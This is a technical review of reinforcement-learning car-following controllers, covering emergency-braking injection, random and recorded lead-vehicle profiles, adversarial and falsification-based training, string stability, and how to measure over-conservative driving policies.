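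Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Going from no braking to braking at 5 m/s² within a single round incurs a jerk penalty of 2.5, which is more than the largest safety penalty for that round. Spreading the same change over a second reduces the total jerk penalty to 0.25. The jerk term therefore pushes the policy toward smooth braking, even in an emergency.

This reward largely fixes in advance the distance the policy should keep. To stop from 15 m/s at 9 m/s² after a reaction time of one round, the ego vehicle needs 14 m, so a gap of 24.5 m is enough even if the lead vehicle stops instantly. The network trained by Prebet and colleagues had to learn a safe gap largely from crashes, while this one mainly had to learn when and how hard to brake. Its discount factor of 0.95 per round also gives an effective horizon of only 20 rounds, or two seconds, so training gave it little incentive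 to prepare for later emergencies beyond keeping the rewarded gap.

### Two networks, one for the open road

Hart and colleagues trained two policies with DDPG and had the ego vehicle apply the lower of the two accelerations they chose. A network with 16 hidden neurons learned to drive at the desired speed on an empty road. A second network, with two layers of 32 neurons, learned to follow the lead vehicle. Training them separately guards against the problem that Bombarda and colleagues found in highway-env, where an agent slowed to a standstill once it saw no car ahead. It also prevents emergencies in the car-following training from reducing practice on the open road.

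Training was quite unstable for both policies, and Hart and colleagues planned to switch to TD3.

### The emergency test

The test began with the lead vehicle standing still 200 m ahead. The ego vehicle accelerated to 15 m/s, began to brake when the gap fell below 70 m, and stopped about 2 m behind the lead vehicle without braking much harder than 2 m/s². The lead vehicle then drove off, and 16 seconds later it braked at 9 m/s² to a full stop. The ego vehicle, which was close to its desired gap at that moment, braked at up to about 5 m/s² and did not crash. Its jerk exceeded the comfortable limit of 1.5 m/s³ only at the start of the manoeuvre.

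The policy had learned to respond to sustained braking, even though such braking was rare in its training, and it needed little more than half its braking power. But this was a single scripted run that started from a comfortable gap. Prebet and colleagues found thousands of unsafe regions in a network that had passed 1,000 emergency runs, and nobody has searched this policy in the same way.

### Gap, comfort and the damping of speed waves

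The gap to the lead vehicle is the most direct evidence of whether the policy was more cautious than it needed to be. Hart and colleagues trained three versions with desired time gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds and placed each behind a lead vehicle that reproduced a real drive recorded in Naples. Whenever the cars were moving, each version kept approximately the time gap that its reward specified, so the random braking had not made the policies follow at a noticeably greater distance than their designers asked for.

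That distance is already longer than safety strictly requires. If both cars can brake at 9 m/s² and the ego vehicle reacts within one round, the safe distance at 15 m/s is only 1.5 m. The remaining 23 m make the driving more comfortable and more like a human's.

Another test places several copies of the policy in a line. When the first car slows down, each car behind it reacts to the one ahead. If each brakes a little harder than the car in front, the disturbance grows along the line until cars far behind come to a stop. Traffic researchers call a policy *string-stable* if each car instead brakes a little more gently, so that the disturbance dies out. This test reveals overreaction, a form of caution that can look harmless when a single car is tested.

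Hart and colleagues put five copies of their policy behind a lead vehicle whose speed came from the random process, and then behind the lead vehicle recorded in Naples. In both cases, the variation in acceleration decreased from the front of the line to the back. In the Naples test, the first three copies also accelerated and braked less than the three human drivers who had followed the same lead vehicle. Platoons that mixed cars with the three desired time gaps damped the disturbance regardless of the cars' order.

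The result with the recorded lead vehicle is more informative, because the random lead vehicle's speed jitters so much from round to round that almost any smooth follower would reduce the variation. Two speed profiles also can't establish string stability in general, although the preprint describes the policy as "unconditionally string stable". Damping doesn't rule out over-caution either, because a policy that keeps an enormous gap can easily absorb a slowdown. The preprint's policy damped the waves while keeping its target gap, which is better evidence against over-caution than damping alone.

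### Comparison with the Intelligent Driver Model

Hart and colleagues compared their policy with the Intelligent Driver Model, the rule that controls the other cars in highway-env. In one comparison, both followed 15 recorded lead vehicles, using the same desired speed, gap and comfortable deceleration. The minimum time to collision (the time until impact if neither car changed speed) was 1.99 seconds for the policy and 2.04 seconds for the model. The policy reached its minimum when the human driver ahead braked to a standstill at about 6 m/s². Apart from the most critical moments, the policy had longer times to collision, although the model kept a slightly larger gap most of the time. This again suggests that the policy was not over-cautious, at least relative to a standard model.

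Hart and colleagues also fitted the model's parameters to one human driver in Naples and used the same values in the policy's reward. The policy matched that driver's gaps more closely than the model did, with a total squared error of 389 compared with 418, and earned about 2 per cent more reward. It had trained only on random speed profiles, so this is some evidence that the artificial traffic did not distort its ordinary driving. But the comparison covers only one driver, and they scored both methods on the same drive they had used to fit the parameters.

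### Training on recorded driving

Many earlier car-following policies learned by following recorded lead vehicles. For example, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, wanted their policy to imitate human drivers and improve on them. Recordings show how real people drive but contain few emergencies. Hart's doctoral thesis (2025), *Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies*, describes the same problem in obstacle avoidance and in artificial environments modelled on natural traffic, where dangerous situations were rare and policies did poorly in extreme ones.

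Braking limits, as well as the lack of emergencies, may explain why such policies crash. The 2021 preprint criticises earlier policies for limiting the ego vehicle's braking too tightly for an emergency stop, and Kumar and colleagues list 3 and 4 m/s² as common limits. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 24.5 m, and the lead vehicle brakes at 9 m/s², stopping after 12.5 m. The ego vehicle then has 37 m in which to stop but needs 37.5 m at 3 m/s², so it crashes even if it brakes at once. A comparison between training on recorded and random speed profiles therefore isolates the effect of the data only if both policies have the same braking limit.

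### A range of disturbances or one fixed event

The random process, unlike a scripted brake that never ends, produces mild slowdowns, stops followed by a restart, and lead vehicles that pull away. The learner can practise both partial and full braking, and every episode still includes ordinary following. This variety probably helps explain why the policy drove comfortably behind real lead vehicles that were not in its training.

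Random speed profiles give the designer little control over the worst case. If a policy needs many full stops to learn from, for instance because its reward does not specify a sufficient gap, one qualifying round in 1,300 may be too few. A designer could let the speed vary at random and occasionally force a full stop. An experiment to test this mixture would have to hold the reward and brakes fixed and compare it with the random process alone and the scripted brake alone, in both emergencies and ordinary traffic.

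### A later application at traffic lights

Kumar and colleagues trained policies for a road with traffic lights on 95 lead-vehicle speed profiles recorded by drones in Athens and 200 generated by the random process. In tests behind the other 63 recorded vehicles, the policies never crashed. They kept smaller gaps than the human drivers, with similar times to collision. They also avoided a crash when a simulated lead vehicle braked to a standstill at 6 m/s² and later at 5 m/s², although the ego vehicle could brake at no more than 4 m/s².

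The random profiles may not have contributed much to this success. Kumar and colleagues say they kept the lead vehicle's acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². Their published equation does not enforce this range, but if their simulator did, the random profiles contained no hard braking.

Kumar and colleagues also added an override that brakes fully whenever the gap falls below a calculated safe distance. When both cars travel at the same speed, this distance is only 2 m shorter than the desired gap set by the reward, and it grows quickly once the lead vehicle slows. If both cars were travelling at 12.5 m/s with the desired gap between them, the override would take over about a tenth of a second after the lead vehicle began to brake at 6 m/s². They do not say whether the override was active in the emergency test. They also did not train a policy on the recorded vehicles alone for comparison.

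## Lead vehicles that search for collisions

The frequency of scripted emergency braking or random slowdowns does not depend on whether the ego vehicle can cope with them. An optimiser can instead search for the timing and manoeuvre that make the current policy crash. The designer then no longer directly controls how often hazards occur, because that depends on how often the search succeeds, which should fall as the policy improves. The designer still sets the lead vehicle's maximum braking and minimum speed, and these limits determine how much distance the policy has to learn to keep.

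### Two learners with opposite goals

The driving studies build on a method for simulated robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained two policies in the same simulation. The *protagonist* performs the task, such as running or hopping, and the *adversary* applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body. This adversary acts in every round, whereas the one studied by Tessler and colleagues takes over the controls with a fixed probability.

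The adversary's reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed, so the two play a zero-sum game:

max_μ min_ν E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …],

where μ is the protagonist's policy, ν is the adversary's, and the rewards are the protagonist's. The probability of a disturbance appears nowhere in this objective.

Solving the game exactly would take far too much computation, so Pinto and colleagues train the two players in turn. They improve the protagonist for a number of iterations while holding the adversary fixed, then do the reverse, and repeat. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist might learn to counter only one set of pushes. Pinto and colleagues also limit the adversary's strength, because very large forces make learning unstable and a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

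The adversary sometimes finds an attack that a designer might not think of. In the pole-balancing task, when the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the trained adversary pushes the pole forwards. The cart then has to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and may run out of track. Pushing the pole backwards seems the more obvious attack, but the protagonist can counter it by slowing the cart.

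Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. They reported that training with the adversary improved average reward on four of the five tasks, even when they tested the policies without disturbance. Both methods did equally well on the fifth, the balancing task. The benefit was smaller for the best single policies. The best policy trained with the adversary scored about 7 per cent higher on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The higher average on those last two tasks must therefore have come from fewer poor training runs.

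This early result raised hopes that training could make policies robust without reducing their performance in ordinary conditions. In later experiments by Nie and colleagues, however, the related takeover method lowered the return without disturbances on all four robots.

### A lead vehicle rewarded for short headways

In car-following, the adversary can be the car in front. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, trained a lead vehicle to make the car behind run into it. They tested it against two existing policies, one trained by imitating a simulated driver and the other by reinforcement learning. Both policies had a target headway of 2 seconds, where headway is the gap divided by the following car's speed.

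The lead vehicle observes the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference between the two cars' speeds, and the headway. It chooses its own acceleration every 40 milliseconds. Its reward at each step is one divided by the headway, capped at 100. The reward is 0.5 when the follower is at its target headway and rises steeply as the cars get closer. An episode lasts five minutes or until a collision. The road's friction varies between episodes, and none of the policies can observe it.

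Kuutti and colleagues limited the lead vehicle's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² and tried four speed ranges. They wanted the lead vehicle to drive plausibly and the follower to be at fault in collisions. They note that an earlier adversary without such limits approached its target from behind at high speed, and a crash of that kind reveals little about the target's policy.

The limits seem to leave a careful follower enough room. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with a 2-second headway, or 60 m, and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² down to 12 m/s. On the most slippery road tested, the follower can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². If it also reacts a second late, the gap shrinks by about 32 m and the cars still don't collide.

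The imitation policy nevertheless crashed often. The table shows the number of collisions in 2,500 episodes, averaged over five training runs of the lead vehicle.

| Lead vehicle's speed range | Imitation policy | Reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 m/s | 487 | 0 |
| 12 to 35 m/s | 644 | 2 |
| 12 to 30 m/s | 800 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 m/s | 315 | 1 |

Kuutti and colleagues describe two patterns behind these crashes. In one training run, the lead vehicle repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower approached while accelerating hard, and then braked at full force. In another, the lead vehicle slowed both cars down, accelerated to its top speed, and braked once the follower sped up after it.

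Both patterns exploit the same flaw. Whenever the headway exceeds 2 seconds, the imitation policy accelerates to close the gap, even if the car ahead is already braking and the difference in speed is large. A scripted brake that begins when the follower is at its target headway would mostly miss this flaw, which appears only while the follower is catching up.

In earlier tests, both policies drove for ten simulated hours without a collision behind lead vehicles that followed hand-written manoeuvres, including emergency ones. The imitation policy looked safer in those tests, with a minimum headway of 1.74 seconds compared with 1.11 for the reinforcement-learning policy, but the reinforcement-learning policy was safer behind the adversarial lead vehicle.

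The adversary also had far more time. Ten hours amount to 120 full episodes, and it needed an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, or roughly 20 to 86 hours of driving, to cause its first collision with the imitation policy, depending on the speed range. A longer series of hand-written or random manoeuvres might also have found collisions, but Kuutti and colleagues did not run one for comparison.

The speed limits also exclude an important case, a full stop, because the lead vehicle cannot drive below 12 m/s. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the follower's reaction time multiplied by the lead vehicle's drop in speed. With a one-second reaction time, the gap shrinks by 18 m when the lead vehicle slows from 30 to 12 m/s, and by 30 m when it stops completely. A policy could therefore avoid a collision in every attack within these limits and still follow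 too closely to avoid one if the lead vehicle stopped.

### Training the follower against many adversaries

The 2020 study only tested policies. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, used the same kind of lead vehicle to retrain the imitation policy. They chose the speed range in which the policy had crashed most often, 12 to 30 m/s, and kept the acceleration limits.

The method, Adversarially Robust Control, trains both networks on the adversary's *loss*, L, a number that training lowers or raises by adjusting the networks' weights. The adversary minimises L, which steers it towards actions that earn it more reward, while the follower maximises L. The adversary now also observes the follower's action, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in that action would change L, and the follower needs no reward of its own.

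With nothing else to aim for, however, the follower has no reason to make progress. The adversary earns less the longer the headway is, so the follower can spoil its reward by dropping further and further back. Kuutti and colleagues counter this with a *distillation loss*, which penalises the follower for departing from what the original policy would have done in the same state. The follower minimises

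−L + λ·|a − a₀|,

where a is its action, a₀ is the original policy's action, and λ is a weight, here 50,000. The added term is meant to preserve ordinary driving, which the follower might otherwise forget while training on emergencies.

They also expected a single adversary to get stuck on one strategy, so they trained the follower in up to 50 simulations at once, each with its own adversary. The follower learned from every simulation, while each adversary learned only from its own.

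Kuutti and colleagues tested each finished policy in ordinary highway driving and then trained five new adversaries against it. The table's last column gives the average number of collisions that a new adversary caused in 2,500 episodes.

| Follower | Average headway in ordinary driving | Collisions in ordinary driving | Collisions with a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
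| One fixed adversary, no distillation loss | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One adversary that keeps learning | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10 adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
| 25 adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

With 25 adversaries, collisions fell by 90.25 per cent, from 800 to 78, and average headway in ordinary driving stayed the same. This is much better evidence than the emergency-trained highway controller offers, because Kuutti and colleagues measured ordinary driving directly and looked for new attacks after training. But the new adversaries had the same limits and reward as the old ones, so the test does not cover full stops.

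The policy in the second row never crashed, but it was overly cautious, staying an average of 585 m behind the car ahead. The policy in the third row, trained against one unchanging adversary with the distillation loss, had the opposite problem. It crashed in ordinary traffic and in nearly every episode with a new adversary.

Letting the single adversary keep learning restored ordinary driving, but the policy was still easier to attack than the original policy. It became more robust than the original only when it trained against several adversaries. Collisions rose with 50 adversaries, and Kuutti and colleagues suggest that the follower had too few episodes against each one to learn how to counter it. Every version trained for 2,500 episodes in total, which left about 50 per adversary, compared with 100 when there were 25.

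It is less certain how much of the unchanged headway is due to the distillation loss, because the only version trained without that loss faced a single fixed adversary. A policy trained against 25 adversaries without the loss might or might not have fallen as far behind as the policy in the second row. The loss also requires an original policy that already drives well in ordinary traffic. If the original had been too timid, the loss would have preserved its timidity.

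### Searching for violations of a written rule

A search can also do without a second learner. *Falsification* is an engineering method that looks for inputs that make a system break a stated rule. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used it to create training traffic. They wrote the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time:

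□(¬collision ∧ ¬reverse).

The box stands for "at every moment", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The ego vehicle must never collide or drive backwards.

If each run could only pass or fail, a search would have nothing to guide it until it found a failure. Wang and colleagues therefore score runs by how close they came to breaking the rule, a measure called *robustness*. At each moment, the score is the distance from a collision or from reversing, whichever is smaller. The score for the whole run is the lowest of these values. Leaving reversing aside, a run in which the gap never fell below 8 m scores higher than one in which it fell to half a metre, and a collision makes the score negative.

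The search uses the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw many cases at random, each consisting of a starting position, a starting speed and a sequence of accelerations for the lead vehicle.
2. Simulate the current policy in each case and rank the cases by robustness.
3. Keep the few cases with the lowest scores and change the random distribution so that it produces more cases like them.
4. Repeat until the distribution stops changing.

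Wang and colleagues first trained the policy for 200,000 steps without an adversary, because early interference from one slowed its learning. They then ran the search every ten training iterations. Each search supplied ten cases, and the simulator picked among them at random for further training. Their lead vehicle follows its planned accelerations whatever the ego vehicle does, whereas the one Kuutti and colleagues trained reacts from moment to moment.

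To keep each case solvable, they never let the lead vehicle start closer than the safe distance. They assumed both cars can brake at 10 m/s² and the ego vehicle reacts within 0.3 seconds. The minimum gap is then 7.5 m when both cars start at 25 m/s, and 34 m when the ego vehicle starts at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle at 20 m/s. Prebet and colleagues started most of their training episodes in recoverable states for the same reason.

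### Results for braking assistance and cruise control

Wang and colleagues trained policies for two systems, a braking assistant and a cruise control. The braking assistant only has to avoid collisions and reversing. The cruise control also has to keep a safe distance and keep up with the lead vehicle. Both policies observe the lead vehicle's acceleration, so they can detect a hard brake as soon as it begins.

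For each system, they compared three methods: ordinary training behind lead vehicles recorded on German highways, training against a learned adversary as Pinto and colleagues proposed, and training with falsification. They trained ten policies per method from different random seeds and tested them in 28,037 recorded scenarios and an equal number of random ones. The table lists the average collision rates.

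| Training method | Braking assistance, recorded traffic | Braking assistance, random traffic | Cruise control, recorded traffic | Cruise control, random traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0% | 0% |

For braking assistance, the learned adversary reduced collisions by about 40 per cent, while falsification reduced them by more than 99 per cent. With ten seeds per method, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

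Wang and colleagues suggest that falsification did so much better because a learned adversary looks for situations in which the policy earns little reward, and these need not be dangerous. This could explain the cruise control results, because that system also loses reward for driving too slowly. It explains the braking assistance results less well, because there the policy loses reward only by colliding or reversing, so the adversary's reward was already tied to the safety rule.

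A more likely explanation for braking assistance is that the learned adversary received no signal until it caused a violation, whereas the falsification search used a robustness score that measured how close each attempt came to one. The falsification tool also set the starting gap, while the other two methods drew it at random between the safe distance and 40 m beyond it. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from starting more episodes close to the limit. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that starts close behind the lead vehicle but uses no search.

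The braking results cannot rule out over-caution. The reward is −1 for a collision or for reversing and 0 otherwise, so a car that stops and never moves again earns the maximum reward. The cruise control results are more informative, because that system is penalised for driving slower than the lead vehicle. Its total reward was slightly higher with falsification than with the other methods. But it also violated the safe distance much less often, which raises the reward and could offset a penalty for driving more slowly. Wang and colleagues do not report average speed or average gap, which would show whether the system became over-cautious.

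### How much depends on the attacker

The number of collisions a search finds depends on the searcher as well as the policy. In *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a driving policy that crashed in only 5 per cent of tests when the lead vehicle simply braked. They then trained other vehicles as a *red team* to expose the policy's weaknesses. The ego vehicle can steer around the braking car, so the red team can also try to block its escape.

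Chen and colleagues trained the red team with four learning algorithms. A single attacking vehicle raised the collision rate to 37 per cent with the weakest algorithm and to 75 per cent with the strongest, which was their own. With several attacking vehicles, the rates ranged from 55 to 85 per cent. The driving policy was the same throughout, so testing it against only the weakest single attacker would have produced about half as many collisions as testing it against the strongest. A low collision rate against a learned adversary may therefore be due to a weak adversary rather than a good driving policy.

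Chen and colleagues' best algorithm rules out actions that would break traffic laws or cause deliberate collisions, and penalises the attackers for failing to respond when the ego vehicle changes lane. But they do not report how many of the crashes the ego vehicle could have avoided, so the 85 per cent does not measure only the policy's mistakes. They left retraining the policy against these attackers to future work.

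*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two search methods, a learned adversary and cross-entropy search. The targets were cars with conventional adaptive cruise control, which in one scenario could also change lanes. An attack counted only if it caused an accident among the target cars while the attacker stayed safe. The table gives averages over four repetitions of 1,000 samples each.

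| | Cross-entropy search | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found, single lane | 528 | 104 |
| Failures found, several lanes | 118 | 155 |
| Time per simulation, single lane | 3.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Time per simulation, several lanes | 2.2 s | 7.2 s |

The learned adversary found more failures per sample than cross-entropy search on the multi-lane road but far fewer in a single lane. It also took longer per simulation. Cross-entropy search found about ten times as many failures per second in a single lane and about two and a half times as many on the multi-lane road.

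Chang and colleagues also measured how widely the failures spread over the possible situations. The learned adversary did slightly better on both of their measures with a single lane, but the two measures gave conflicting results with several lanes. They conclude that the learned adversary finds more realistic failures, judging realism by how closely its driving resembled that of a non-adversarial driver. Its driving was closer on average in both scenarios, but the differences were smaller than the variation between repetitions, so the evidence is weak.

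The learned adversary's main advantage may be flexibility, because it controlled steering and acceleration directly, while cross-entropy search varied the settings of a manoeuvre template written by the researchers. Chang and colleagues suggest that the template partly explains why cross-entropy search did so well in a single lane. They tested existing controllers and did not train one on the failures.

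### Search compared with fixed injection

None of these experiments trained a second policy on scripted braking at a fixed rate to test whether searching for collisions justified the extra effort, so the comparison has to rest on indirect evidence.

Fixed injection needs less computation because starting a scripted brake takes no extra simulation. A cross-entropy search simulates many cases and discards most of them, and a learned adversary needs its own training. For a car at its safe distance in a single lane, elementary mechanics shows that the worst case is a lead vehicle that immediately brakes as hard as it can and keeps braking. The designer could write this manoeuvre down without using computing time to search for it. The extra computation is easier to justify on a road with several lanes, where no simple formula gives the worst case, or when the policy has an unusual flaw, such as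 accelerating towards a braking car.

Search can also cover a narrow range of events. Each lead vehicle that Kuutti and colleagues trained in 2020 tended to settle on one way of causing collisions, and the driving policy had to be retrained against 25 of these vehicles to become robust to most new ones. A script reliably covers the event its designer wrote, but no others. The two methods could complement each other. For example, a designer could add occasional scripted full stops to training against lead vehicles that otherwise never drive below 12 m/s.

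Fixed injection gives the learner a stable problem because the traffic statistics stay the same throughout training. A learning adversary changes as the policy changes, so gains against the current adversary may not carry over to later versions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) lists the typical problems with an attacker that seeks only collisions: it can overwhelm the policy and destabilise training, or settle on unrealistic attacks.

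An injected event can be unrealistic in itself as well as in how often it occurs. A scripted brake at 5 m/s² happens too often in training, but real cars do brake like that. A manoeuvre found by search may be one that no driver would perform or that no driver could survive. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, a rule-based driver that knew the other cars' future movements still failed in 606, or about 4 per cent, of the scenarios from an ordinary adversarial generator. Retraining the generator to prefer scenarios that this driver could handle reduced the number to 20. The average shortest time to collision barely changed, so the scenarios remained about as dangerous.

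*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* keeps the search close to real traffic. It gives each possible movement Y of the other car a training probability proportional to

p(Y)·e^(−J(Y)/τ),

where p(Y) is the probability of that movement in ordinary traffic, J(Y) is the return that the current policy earns when it happens, and τ is a constant that the designer chooses. A small τ selects almost nothing but the worst case, while a large τ leaves traffic nearly as it was.

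With this formula, the search adjusts the injection probability as the policy improves. Suppose that the lead vehicle brakes hard in 1 per cent of ordinary episodes, that the policy earns 0 in those episodes and 10 in the others, and that τ is 2. Hard braking then makes up 60 per cent of the training episodes. Once the policy has learned to earn 8 when the lead vehicle brakes hard, that share falls to about 3 per cent. With fixed injection, the share would stay at the value the designer chose, even after the policy had learned to handle hard braking.

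### The missing test of how often hazards occur

The experiments with hazards found by search do not isolate the effect of the injection probability. Pinto and colleagues varied whether an adversary was present, Kuutti and colleagues varied the number of adversaries, and Wang and colleagues varied how hazards were found. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, the chance of generating a new adversarial scenario at the start of an episode rises from zero to 90 per cent by the middle of training and stays there, but the designers chose this schedule in advance.

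The closest thing to a test is *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), which uses a different kind of training. Its driving planners learn from pairs of trajectories, one of which is marked as better. The original data contained no lead vehicle that stopped. The researchers added pairs with dangerous manoeuvres by other cars, which made up about 10 per cent of the data in one version and about 25 per cent in another. The second version also had more dangerous examples, 500 instead of 162, so the comparison can't separate the effect of frequency from that of quantity.

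The added pairs did little for emergency braking, where the failure rate remained at about 51 per cent, because the planners learned to prefer braking that was too weak. For the sake of comfort, the trajectories marked as better never braked harder than 4 m/s², while the car ahead braked at 1 g, or 9.8 m/s². Such weak braking cannot prevent a crash at short gaps, however many emergencies the training data contain. The tight braking limits of some earlier car-following policies caused the same problem.

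## Over-conservative policies, their causes and their remedies

To recognise an over-conservative policy, a researcher has to know how much performance a policy must give up to handle the stated worst case. Few studies calculate this, so most cannot distinguish excessive caution from necessary caution or from poor driving.

### Measuring over-caution

Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π in ordinary traffic. Write π_free for the policy that does best in ordinary traffic alone, and π_safe for the one that does best there while also surviving every emergency in the stated worst case. The return that a trained policy π gives up then splits into two parts:

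J(π_free) − J(π) = [J(π_free) − J(π_safe)] + [J(π_safe) − J(π)].

The first bracket is the price of necessary caution. The second is what the policy wastes, through over-caution or for some other reason.

Suppose each extra metre of gap to the car ahead lowers the reward by 0.004 per round. The best policy for ordinary traffic keeps a gap of 10 m, the safe distance is 25 m, and the trained policy keeps 60 m. The trained policy therefore loses 0.20 per round, of which 0.06 is needed for safety and the remaining 0.14 is due to over-caution. Most studies report only the total, because outside car-following nobody has calculated the best safe policy. The total overstates over-caution whenever the worst case requires some caution.

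Reward is the easiest measure to collect, but it usually combines speed with comfort and accuracy, so a low reward may reflect bad steering rather than excessive caution. Speed is a more direct measure, but a car can match the speed of traffic while staying far behind it. The car-following policy that Kuutti and colleagues trained without a distillation loss stayed 585 m behind the lead vehicle, which a test of speed alone might not have revealed.

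The gap in excess of the safe distance does reveal an over-conservative policy. It also harms other drivers, because larger gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If 5 m cars travel at 25 m/s with gaps of 25 m, about 3,000 pass a given point each hour, compared with fewer than 1,000 when the gaps are 87.5 m.

A policy can also keep a normal average gap but brake at every slight slowdown ahead. Researchers can detect this by counting the rounds in which the policy brakes even though holding speed would be safe, excluding braking that has another purpose, such as obeying a speed limit.

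### Hostile and semi-competitive adversaries

Training against an adversary can make a policy too cautious, but it can also make the policy both less safe and less efficient. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, measured safety and efficiency separately, so we can tell these outcomes apart.

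The simulated car had to keep to a lane or change lanes on a straight three-lane road with no other vehicles. It started in the centre lane at 10 m/s, and the simulator picked a target lane at random. Every 0.05 seconds, the policy chose an acceleration of up to 3 m/s² in either direction and a steering angle of up to 20 degrees. The adversary could change each by up to 20 per cent of its limit. An episode lasted ten seconds unless the car left the road, which counted as a collision. Caution in this task means slow or hesitant driving, since there is no gap to other vehicles to measure.

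The policy received a reward of up to 3 per round for staying within 5 cm of the target lane's centre and up to 0.5 for speed, with small penalties for steering and accelerating. Leaving the road carried a penalty of 5. The maximum reward for a 200-round episode was 700.

In the purely hostile version of the game, the adversary's reward r₂ is the negative of the policy's reward r₁, as in the original minimax training by Pinto and colleagues. The adversary then nearly always does best with the largest disturbance it can produce. Ma and colleagues saw three kinds of failure in this version. Some policies became too conservative, some never recovered from early failures and kept performing poorly, and some learned to handle only full-strength disturbances because the adversary always pushed at full strength.

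In the semi-competitive version, the adversary also earns a cooperative reward r_c for restraint:

r₂ = −r₁ + r_c.

The adversary receives a bonus of 3 for keeping its acceleration disturbance below the limit and another 3 for doing the same with its steering disturbance. Early in training, weak and strong disturbances harm a poor policy about equally, so the adversary tends to use weak ones and collect the bonus. As the policy improves, weak disturbances stop working and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to do harm. The difficulty therefore rises with the policy's ability, without a hand-set schedule.

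The adversary has to centre its disturbances below the limit, even though a disturbance just under the limit still earns the full bonus. It draws disturbances from a normal distribution, and if that distribution were centred on the limit, about half the draws would reach the limit and earn no bonus.

The published rewards suggest another reason why the semi-competitive adversary is easier to learn from. In the hostile game, the adversary loses whatever the policy earns, so it gains by ending a good drive early. In the semi-competitive game, two restrained disturbances earn it 6 per round, so it nets at least 2.5 even when the car drives perfectly. Forcing the car off the road earns it a single reward of at most 11 and forfeits every later round. If training used the rewards as printed, the adversary did best by disrupting the car's driving while keeping it on the road, which gave the policy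 long episodes to learn from.

### Two ways to solve the game

Ma and colleagues trained policies for both versions of the game with two methods. The first was the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues, with five updates to the policy and then five to the adversary. Each player trains against the other's latest version, so both may keep adapting only to each other's most recent behavior.

The second method, *neural fictitious self-play*, gives each player two networks. One learns the best response to the opponent, and the other learns the average of the player's past behaviour. Each best response trains against the opponent's average behaviour, so an adversary's latest strategy has limited influence. Training against many adversaries at once, as Kuutti and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose.

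Ma and colleagues trained four policies, one for each combination of the two game versions and two methods, and compared them with a fifth trained without disturbances for about the same computing time. They ran each policy 500 times per test and recorded its failure rate and average path reward. They removed the collision penalty from the path reward to keep the two measures separate, but a car that leaves the road early still misses the reward for the rest of its drive.

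Disturbances were first drawn at random and shifted step by step towards the largest allowed size. The policy that combined the semi-competitive game with fictitious self-play never failed, and it earned the most reward under the harshest disturbances. The ordinary policy was nearly as safe, but its reward fell faster.

Next they trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The combined policy again had no failures and kept a reward of about 400. The ordinary policy began with a high reward and no failures but deteriorated quickly as the adversary learned.

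The last two tests changed the car and added random disturbances. In one, the steering angle could change by at most 4.5 degrees per round, to imitate the slow steering that Ma and colleagues had observed on a real test vehicle. All the adversarially trained policies earned lower rewards than the ordinary one, and many were less safe. Only the combined policy was safer, with a slightly lower reward. In the other test, the distance from the car's centre of mass to each axle varied between 0.5 and 2.5 m, and the results were similar.

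Across the tests, most of the adversarially trained policies were both less safe and less efficient than ordinarily trained ones. A study that measured only lost reward could have mistaken them for over-cautious policies, which give up performance for unnecessary safety. Ma and colleagues think that training settled at a poor equilibrium because the adversary had become too strong for the policy to recover.

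The combined policy earned somewhat less reward in exchange for safety. We cannot tell how much of that caution was necessary, because nobody has calculated the best safe policy for this task. Ma and colleagues also describe only one trained network per method, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance. They ran every test in simulation and left trials on the real vehicle to later work.

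### When braking too hard causes the crash

The safe-distance formula covers only the car ahead, so it treats extra braking as harmless even when another vehicle is close behind and the braking can cause a crash.

Suppose a lead vehicle, the ego vehicle and a truck travel in that order at 20 m/s, 12 m apart. The lead vehicle brakes at 7.5 m/s² and stops after 26.7 m. The truck brakes at the same moment but manages only 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m. If the ego vehicle also brakes at 7.5 m/s², it stops 12 m behind the lead vehicle, but the truck has only 38.7 m to stop and hits it. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops after 33.3 m, with about 5 m to spare at each end. Any steady deceleration between about 5.2 and 7.1 m/s² avoids both collisions.

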